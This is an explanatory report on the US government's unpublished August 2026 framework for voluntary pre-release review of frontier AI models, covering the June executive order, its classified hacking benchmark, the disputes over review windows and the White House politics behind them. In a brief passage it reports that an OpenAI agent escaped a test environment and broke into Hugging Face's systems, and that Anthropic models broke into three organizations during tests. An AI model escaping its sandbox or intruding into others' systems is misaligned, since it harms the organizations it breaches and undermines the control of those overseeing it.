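# The Trump Administration's Unpublished AI Safety Rules of August 2026

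## What was reported in August 2026 and what led to it

In early August 2026, a White House official announced that the Trump administration had finished a voluntary framework for the government to review the most advanced AI models before release. The administration did not publish the text. It described the contents to companies at a White House briefing, but not to other companies, outside researchers or allied governments.

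The framework originated in Executive Order 14409 (the June order), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design an arrangement under which AI developers could show the government their most capable models before release. The administration had spent its first year opposing AI regulation, and much of its change of course followed one company's announcement in April.

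### Frontier models and software flaws

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Few companies build them. PBS listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the "frontier labs" in its report on the signing of the June order.

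Models can also be closed or open. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through the developer's service, so it can watch for misuse, refuse some requests or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

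In 2026 the government worried mostly about hacking. All large programs contain errors, and some errors let an outsider crash a machine, steal its data or take control of it. Security specialists call such an error a vulnerability, and a working method of abusing it an exploit. The most valuable vulnerabilities are zero-days, which the software's developers do not know about and so have not fixed. Until recently, few experts could find zero-days in well-tested software, and their scarcity helped protect it. A model that finds zero-days cheaply helps defenders, who can repair them. It helps attackers just as much, and they can strike before thousands of hospitals and local utilities have installed the repair.

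### An administration opposed to AI regulation

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defense, to make companies training the largest models share certain safety test results with the government. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed officials to identify what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or undo anything that stood in the way of American AI dominance.

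Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. More than 60 countries, including China, endorsed a declaration on responsible AI at the summit. The United States did not endorse it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025).

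In December 2025 Trump wrote in an order that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, 2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

Government testing of AI models never quite stopped, though. Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its abbreviation has been CAISSI since autumn 2026, and this report uses that form from here on. CAISSI kept evaluating models, including one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) recounts. Observers had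 expected it to drop safety work in favor of speeding up the industry.

### Mythos and the reversal of spring 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer it to the general public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had used the model over a few weeks to identify thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering.

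Among other flaws, the model found a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. The overall count of flaws is Anthropic's own, but those in these three examples were real enough that the software's maintainers had already patched them.

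Anthropic gave the model to large companies and organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. It also warned that comparable capabilities would soon spread, possibly to developers with less interest in using them safely. That prospect makes the episode a problem for government, because Anthropic held its model back voluntarily and the next developer might not.

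Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the administration had labeled it a national security threat, which the company was fighting in court. Federal agencies were banned from using Anthropic's products. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, published on May 4, reported that after the April announcement the White House began looking for ways around its own ban so that agencies could use Mythos.

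The same article gave the first outline of what became the framework. In the last week of April the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office for cybersecurity policy, held two meetings on the security risks of advanced models, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. ONCD was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models before federal, state and local governments used them. The New York Times had reported earlier that day that Trump might sign an order directing several agencies to test new models. A White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation. One of Axios' sources said work on the testing plan had begun before Mythos, so Anthropic's announcement probably sped up existing work.

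On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISSI evaluate their models before public release. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements dating from 2024, which the department had since renegotiated. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which models would reach the public only after "they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026) quoted the remark in the Fortune article *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* and described the administration as close to adopting many of the policies it had come to office to undo.

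Hassett's comparison to drug approval implied a much stricter policy than Trump adopted, since a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Inside the administration, economic and technology advisers feared anything that might slow the release of new models, while national security officials feared a major AI-enabled cyberattack. Trump called off the signing of an earlier version on May 21. The order he signed on June 2, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes cooperation voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) still described it as a reversal, and traced it to the alarm that Mythos had caused in Washington. The Congressional Research Service judged that it broadly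 continued the federal government's reliance on voluntary testing. Both descriptions are accurate, because the administration had changed its mind about whether the government should examine new models but still objected to compelling anyone to take part.

### June and July

Officials intervened in model releases before the framework was in place. In mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls, rules that restrict giving specified technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Talks on the framework took place over the same period. On July 2, Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, relayed a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies.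 By late July the White House had shown a draft to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and all three had commented on it.

The next incidents mainly involved AI companies' own models rather than foreign hackers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents, a model set up to carry out tasks by itself, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding, saying its instructions had described the environment as a simulation with no internet access when the models did have access. In the Reuters report *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing*, Rozen (2026) adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House that week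 to discuss the planned tests and his company's coming models.

### August 3: "complete by the deadline"

August 1, a Saturday, passed without a public announcement. On Monday, August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that discussions with industry about next steps had begun. The official would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The June order classifies the tests of models' hacking abilities but not the framework, and many policymakers had expected to read it. The official said that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

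Other outlets confirmed the announcement the same day but learned no more about it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House would discuss the framework with industry on Tuesday. Rozen described the finished product as a set of voluntary cybersecurity tests, but could not learn what the tests measured or whether any results would become public. Trump had asked for both a testing process and a framework for companies in June, and some of the coverage did not distinguish between them.

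### August 4: the briefings

On Tuesday morning Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen details of the framework. This seems to conflict with the reports of a draft in late July. Most likely, three of the four companies had read the draft but none had read the finished text.

ONCD hosted the meetings that day, which were at staff level. Accounts of who attended rely mostly on unnamed sources and do not match exactly. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, added Google and put the total at more than ten. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026),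 a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune two days later that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials went through the framework. Both counts may be right, since there was more than one meeting. Nolan also wrote that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, which the reports from the day itself do not mention.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported the same day, citing three sources, that the White House did not plan to publish the text and would give details only to participating companies. This news made the framework controversial. The White House declined to comment, so the public learned of the decision from the article rather than from an official statement. Companies without an invitation could not learn the terms, and foreign governments could not tell whether they might count among the "trusted partners", the organizations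 allowed to use a reviewed model before its general release. A second article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), partly described the framework's contents, including the exclusion of open models.

### Draft or finished text

Some readers concluded from the coverage on these two days that officials were still writing the rules. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) referred on August 3 to a "forthcoming" framework and to companies reviewing a draft. PYMNTS's *White House Will Present Finalized AI Oversight Framework to Tech Giants Tuesday* (2026) cited a report by The Information that it was unclear whether companies would be asked for feedback or given a final version. On the evening of August 4, Forlini called the text the "current draft", could not establish whether it was final, and noted that people at the meeting had raised the possibility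 of another event.

There is better evidence that the framework was finished than that it was still being drafted. An unnamed White House official, speaking for the administration, said it was finished, and CBS News obtained its own confirmation. Axios' sources, speaking after the briefings, also described the framework as recently completed. Forlini reported uncertainty but cited nobody who said that drafting was continuing. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* still gave August as the date of completion. Officials could revise a finished text, and outsiders have only the administration's word that this one was finished. In August, the administration left open whether it would ever publish the framework and when companies would begin to use it.

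Some critics thought the framework was too weak. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Others, including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, thought it was too strong. Thierer saw a "de facto licensing regime" in which companies would need the government's permission even though no law requires it.

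## What the executive order says and what is known of the framework

The June order is public, but outsiders know the framework only from what people briefed on it told reporters. The two are easy to confuse because the order lists the subjects the framework had to cover but leaves officials to work out nearly all of the terms.

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, has five sections. Section 1 states the order's purpose. Section 2 directs agencies to strengthen the defenses of government computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Section 4 tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and section 5 contains general legal provisions. Only section 3, a few short paragraphs, deals with reviewing models before release.

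### Who had to design the review

Section 3 gave the work jointly to the secretaries of the Treasury, war and homeland security. The secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The secretary of homeland security was to act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and private operators defend their systems.

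These officials had to consult the national cyber director, who heads ONCD, and the president's science and technology adviser. They also had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Commerce Department's AI testing center. The draft that Trump declined to sign in May did not require consulting Commerce, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. Commerce had been testing models since the Biden administration, but it had only an advisory role in designing the new review.

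### The classified benchmark

Under section 3(a), the three departments had to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. The government has not published the tasks, which measure "advanced cyber capabilities", but they might include finding an unknown flaw in a program or combining several flaws to take over a machine, as Mythos did. Officials then set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a covered frontier model.

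Only hacking ability counts under this clause. As the order is worded, the clause would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

The clause does not mention model size either. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the previous federal threshold was the amount of computing used in training, set at 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer could calculate that amount before training began, but it cannot predict a score on a secret test. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, concedes that computing is a poor measure of danger, because cheap further training can greatly change what a model can do. A test of hacking ability comes closer to measuring what the government fears, but developers find it harder to plan around.

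The order puts the NSA director in charge, but it is ambiguous about what the director decides. Officials must "determine the threshold", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director, after consultation with the others. Taken literally, this means the director decides where the threshold lies. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, takes it to mean that the director decides which individual models qualify. The director probably does both, since the office that sets a secret threshold would naturally apply it.

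Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer therefore has no guarantee of seeing how its own model scored.

### Three options for developers

Section 3(b) told the same officials to design "a voluntary framework with AI developers" that would let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model;
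- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"; and
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners.

The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR.

The framework had to include "appropriate" requirements for government access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Developers have good reason to want these protections, because anyone who stole a model's weights would have a working copy of the model. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

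The requirement on "use" is the least clear of these. It could settle whether agencies may do anything with a submitted model besides test it, but the order itself sets no limit. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a separate memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that received a new model might well want to keep using it after testing it.

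The order says the purpose of choosing trusted partners is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Possible candidates appear in Section 2, which directs CISA to help government agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Under the framework, the government would help choose such organizations, which Anthropic had done itself for Mythos in April.

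### No license, and no right to sue

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The May draft was also voluntary but had no such clause, according to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Another Just Security article argues that the administration could not lawfully have used this order to create a permit system anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow one. On that view, the clause mostly confirms an existing limit.

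The clause covers only what section 3 authorizes. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The department used that power against Anthropic on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, which neither authorized nor prevented the action.

Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. Presidents routinely include this provision in executive orders. Here it means that if officials kept a model for 40 days, or never answered a developer's question about whether its model was covered, the developer could not sue under the order and would need some other law or a contract. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies submit their models under agreed security terms. Those terms might amount to a contract, but neither the government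 nor the companies have published them.

### Two common mistakes about the order

The order's window of up to 30 days runs before a model's release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government itself is the first trusted partner. Many news reports, including Forlini's in Fortune and one from CBS News, describe the window as running before the model's public release, which comes later. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, correctly says that the government gets access first, then a limited group of partners, and later the public. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service also describe the sequence correctly.

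The White House may have contributed to the confusion. 高, summarizing a White House fact sheet, wrote that the government and the trusted partners would both have up to 30 days of early access before public release. That would mean a model reaches the public within 30 days of the government first getting access. The order instead puts the partners' early access after the government's and sets no limit on how long the partners' access lasts.

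The other mistake is in Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense*, which explained the framework's absence by writing that the June order "explicitly said it should be classified". The order uses the word "classified" only once, to describe the benchmarking process. It does not classify the framework, though, as Axios noted, it does not require officials to publish it either. The White House was free to release the text and decided against it. The distinction matters legally because an agency can refuse a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public ask for federal records, if the records are classified.

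### What people told reporters about the framework

All public details of the framework come from anonymous accounts, many of them based on memory. Axios reported on September 9 that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version when they presented it in early August. The exact wording is therefore uncertain, and points that several outlets confirmed are more reliable than those from a single source.

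The exclusion of open models is the best-supported detail. "Multiple sources" described it to Axios, and three people confirmed it to Politico, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), though some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets. The text reportedly also says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The exclusion may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Daily Signal, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open models.

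Axios' sources said the framework defined a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan the same.

This definition differs from the order's, which draws no line between closed and open models and tests only for hacking ability. "National security risks" could be a broader category that includes biological weapons, or just a loose description of models above the secret hacking threshold. One of Axios' sources complained in September that officials were in effect telling companies "you know what I mean" and expecting them to recognize a frontier model when they made one. That may be good enough for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose newest models clearly qualify, but it gives little help to a company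 just below them. The sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

Axios' sources also said the government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it, and log in detail who used it.

Axios did not specify whose employees the limit would cover. Nolan took it to apply to the developer's staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model while the government examined it. That would be a substantial rule, because OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July involved an unreleased model. The limit could instead apply to government employees. The order requires protection against insider risk while the government has access, and limits on officials' access would meet that requirement, as would the secure storage and the logs. The second reading fits the order better, but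 only the framework's text could settle the question.

Several officials would take part in each review, and no single office would run it. 高 relayed reports that the White House had put no one department or person in charge of dealing with companies, and that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, shared the lead with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. If that is accurate, Commerce has gained influence since June, when the order gave it only a consulting role.

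Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A near-final model resembles what customers will get, so test results are more likely to apply to the released version. But a developer who learns of a serious problem a few weeks before launch has little time to fix it. Nolan said the advice roughly matched the practice that already existed in July.

Axios reported in September that the final text has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their unreleased models cause. The order had not called for one. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

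Some people in the industry thought officials had given them little guidance on how the framework would work, two sources told the Daily Signal. Others responded that the framework would change as the technology developed. Five weeks later, Axios found that companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. A White House official said work with industry on implementation was continuing. The vagueness may come partly from unfinished work, which publishing the August text would not have fixed.

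### An example: partner access on October 1

Suppose an American laboratory has a closed model with strong hacking abilities and plans to give it to trusted partners on October 1, 2026. The table shows how each of the order's steps would apply to the model.

| Date | Step | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| August | The laboratory asks whether the model is a covered frontier model | Which office answers, and how soon |
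| September 1 | Government access can begin, 30 days before October 1 | Whether earlier testing uses up some of the 30 days |
| September | Officials test the model; the laboratory and the government choose partners | Who decides if they disagree about a partner |
| October 1 | The partners receive the model | Whether the government can ask for more time |
| Later | The laboratory releases the model to the public | How long the partners' stage lasts |

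The first step, determining whether the model is covered, could disrupt the schedule. Officials presumably have to run the benchmark on the model to find out, so they need access before the 30-day window opens. If their answer came on September 10, only 21 days would remain before October 1. The laboratory could accept a shorter review or postpone its partners' access. The order allows both, since 30 days is a maximum and the laboratory sets the date from which officials count back.

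For a model released on October 1, government access could have begun on July 3 under the May draft's 90-day window, or on September 17 under the 14-day window that some in the industry wanted. Because officials want near-final models, a longer window would mean the laboratory would have to finish most of its work earlier or submit a model that would still change.

During September the reviewers may ask for more than test scores. The Congressional Research Service expects that they could ask participants probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of the company's own attempts to make it misbehave. Meanwhile, the laboratory and officials would have to agree on a list of partners, perhaps including a few banks and utilities.

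On October 1 the laboratory can go ahead even if the testers have not finished, because section 3 does not make partner access depend on the government's approval. But the order has no rule on extensions. De Mooy wants one that would let a laboratory release a model when time expires unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it. Without such a rule, a laboratory asked for two more weeks would have to guess what would happen if it refused.

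The order does not set the date of public release. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is a rough guide to the timing. The company gave the model to a small group of partners on June 26 and released it generally 13 days later, on July 9. On the same schedule, the laboratory's model would reach the public on October 14, 43 days after government access began. The order also leaves a gap for a laboratory that plans to skip the partners and release directly to the public, because it measures its window only from partner access.

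If the laboratory declines to take part, it gives the government no access in September, chooses its own partners and releases the model when it likes. The order contains no penalty for this, but Levi and colleagues expect that refusing could put the company at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner itself. Officials also keep their other powers, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the June export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later frontier model. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

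A company might also decline because it does not know the terms, a concern Semafor reported about firms the White House had not briefed. Officials told companies on August 4 that the administration would hold a public event about the framework later that month, but CBS News reported that the text was still unpublished on September 10.

### What outsiders do not know

**The threshold.** Only the government and the people it has told know how capable at hacking a model must be to qualify. Axios described both the threshold and the tests as classified. The government could keep the tests secret and still publish a description of the abilities that trigger a review, which would let companies plan. De Mooy notes that export rules have for decades set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified.

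**The criteria for partners.** The order explains the purpose of partners but doesn't say what qualifies an organization to become one. A company that gets access to a powerful model weeks before its competitors can repair its software sooner and may also build products sooner. De Mooy put the number of organizations with such access at roughly 100 in early August and found no published criteria for choosing them. An organization that officials turn down has no standard to cite, and under section 5(c) it cannot use the order to bring a claim.

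**Foreign governments.** The order's provisions on partners neither include nor exclude foreign governments. When Axios asked in August, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. Britain may depend less than other allies on being included. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release by arrangement with the developers, as Levi and colleagues note, so it could get a model without becoming a partner under the American framework. The framework's nondisclosure terms might affect what the Americans could share with the institute about a model that both had tested, but no public account of the terms covers this.

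**The consequences of a bad result.** The June order does not define a failing grade. Suppose testers found on September 20 that the laboratory's model could break into a common type of banking system. Officials could ask for a delay, a repair or a smaller group of partners, but the laboratory could refuse under section 3. Officials could also use a different law, as they did with Anthropic in June. No public source shows whether the framework specifies when officials should ask and when they should compel. De Mooy proposes a fixed list of outcomes, from "proceed" to restriction under a named legal power, each with written reasons and a right of appeal to another government authority. The order provides none of these, and none of the leaked accounts describes a written decision at the end of a review.

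## The administration's case for voluntary review

The administration argued that it could learn about dangerous models by asking developers for access, and that compelling them would do the country more harm than good. The purpose section of the June order attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also acknowledges that advanced models "introduce new national security considerations", and says the government will address them by working with private companies. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contrasts this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and says that government should partner with innovators.

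### Why officials preferred to ask

Trump's own argument was mainly about China. When he explained in May why he had not signed an earlier draft, he said the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). On this view, Chinese developers can catch up while a finished American model waits for officials. AI companies added that their Chinese rivals faced no equivalent requirements, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. That is only partly true, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI require many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment, though it largely concerns content. An American company would also lose little time if the testing ran while it finished its own checks, rather than holding up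 a finished model for three months.

Cairncross, the national cyber director, made a broader argument on August 4 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. He said a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and would be obsolete 48 hours after the government finished writing it. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that he wanted a flexible information-sharing structure that could adapt after a breach, and that he objected to the "government pen just proceeding in a vacuum". This resembles the familiar industry argument that developers know their models best, since a laboratory's engineers know how they trained a model and what they recently changed, while an official drafting a rule does not.

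Cairncross's point about obsolescence is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one against mandatory review, because Congress could require developers to provide access and leave the tests to an agency, much as the June order leaves the threshold to the NSA director. Developers can also be wrong about their own systems, as Anthropic was about its models' internet access in the break-ins it disclosed in July.

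A voluntary system can also start without Congress. The order gave officials 60 days, while bills that would require testing before release were still proposals. Some cooperation had already begun under agreements the Commerce Department announced in May, which covered tests before release, further assessments afterward and related research, Axios reported. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, described the result as the first federal review framework for frontier models. However, a later president can cancel an executive order as quickly as Trump canceled Biden's. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing appropriations rather than new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the vulnerability clearinghouse it was to lead.

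Finally, the administration could point to existing criminal law. Section 4 of the order, on prosecuting AI-assisted break-ins, relies on statutes on identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud. Someone who hacks a hospital with an AI model commits the same crime as someone who does it by hand, so no new offense is needed. But prosecutors act after the damage, and many hackers live where American courts cannot reach them. The hacking statute also mostly punishes people who enter a computer knowingly or intentionally, so it fits poorly when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems and nobody at its developer meant it to. The same order also set up the reviews, so the administration did not rely on prosecution alone.

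### The draft Trump did not sign

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full text of the draft that Trump was due to sign on May 21. The draft had the same review process as the signed order, except that it allowed government access for up to 90 days.

The text of this draft that Gizmodo printed calls the framework voluntary and contains a clause ruling out a licensing requirement, in the same words that Trump later signed. Several accounts make the draft sound stricter than it was. The Next Web described its 90-day review as mandatory, and an article in Just Security said it lacked the licensing clause.

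Industry officials still disliked parts of it. They wanted a shorter window and wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. One person in the industry asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in software flaws, and also wondered whether a company that had lent a model to the federal government for 90 days could still share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

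The decisive objections seem to have come from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's "AI czar" and still advised the White House. According to the Politico report *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026), Sacks took part in a review of the draft that week, and officials believed he would support it. He began to raise concerns on Wednesday night, and on Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling White House staff or his own staff. He argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal review would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

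Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that day, "I really thought that could have been a blocker." A person familiar with the decision gave Axios a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

Reports disagree about who else influenced him. Axios reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) gave Zuckerberg a key role in the lobbying. Musk and Meta denied this, each saying that the conversation with Trump came only after he had decided, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Four people also told Politico that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend at such short notice. The evidence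 for Sacks's role is better, because a senior White House official and two other people described it and nobody in these reports disputes it.

### From 90 days to 30

Sacks's arguments in May applied equally to voluntary and compulsory review, and for several days it looked as though there might be no order. White House staff disagreed about what should replace the draft. Two senior officials told Politico that the West Wing had split into three camps and that Sacks's camp wanted lighter regulation, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). At the other extreme, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people pushed to make the framework mandatory.

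Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped their case by telling the administration that models would keep getting more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Trump's longtime ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had also written to him, urging him to sign and calling for more oversight of "potentially dangerous" models. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved the order that night and signed it privately the next day.

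The new text was nearly the same as the old one. The 90 days became 30, and officials now had to consult the commerce secretary. The second change was smaller than it looks, because the draft already required them to consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, who works under the secretary. Axios' source credited Sacks and Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, with pushing for the clause against licensing, but they must have secured it before May 21, since it was already in the draft. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

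Sacks wrote that the shorter review window was a "game changer" because companies could now comply "without delaying new model releases", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). The claim is plausible for a laboratory that would spend a month on final checks anyway before giving a model to partners.

Sacks also wrote that people in the negotiations had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos. Routine updates, such as the step from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would be exempt. *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, quotes the post and a White House statement that the government was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". But the order contains no exemption for routine updates, and a slightly improved version of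 a model above the hacking threshold would presumably be above it too. Unless officials wrote the understanding into the framework, companies have only Sacks's account of it.

### Support from the largest developers

OpenAI supported the outlines of the order before Trump postponed it. Chris Lehane, its top lobbyist, told reporters in mid-May that the company wanted to be able to innovate, "but doing it in concert with the government". Anthropic called the signed version "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI" and offered to help carry it out.

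Both companies already let the Commerce Department test their models, so joining would change less for them than for a company new to government review. They also had reason to want a settled process. Axios reported in August that developers wanted to know early whether a model still in development would fall under the framework, because a late answer could disrupt a launch.

The largest developers could also influence the terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen ONCD's draft of the framework by late July and returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reported that the companies asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference and that the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a developer gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. AI companies may test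 many small variations of a model this way, and stopping for officials to examine each one would be slow.

Cairncross had this kind of adjustment in mind, since officials working alone might not have known how often developers run such tests. But it also means the companies under review helped write the terms, and this concession could affect safety. A/B tests often involve real customers, so if a developer may run one on a covered model before the government has examined it, some of the public could be using the model before the review begins. The reports do not say whether the agreement allows that.

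### Trump's objections to Congress in August

Four days after the White House announced that the framework was finished, Punchbowl News published an interview in which Trump said Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business". Asharq Al-Awsat reported the remark on August 7 in *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry 'Out of Business'*. None of the measures under discussion had advanced. They included a requirement that makers of the most powerful systems undergo independent security audits, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Rules as Congress Weighs Tighter Controls* (2026).

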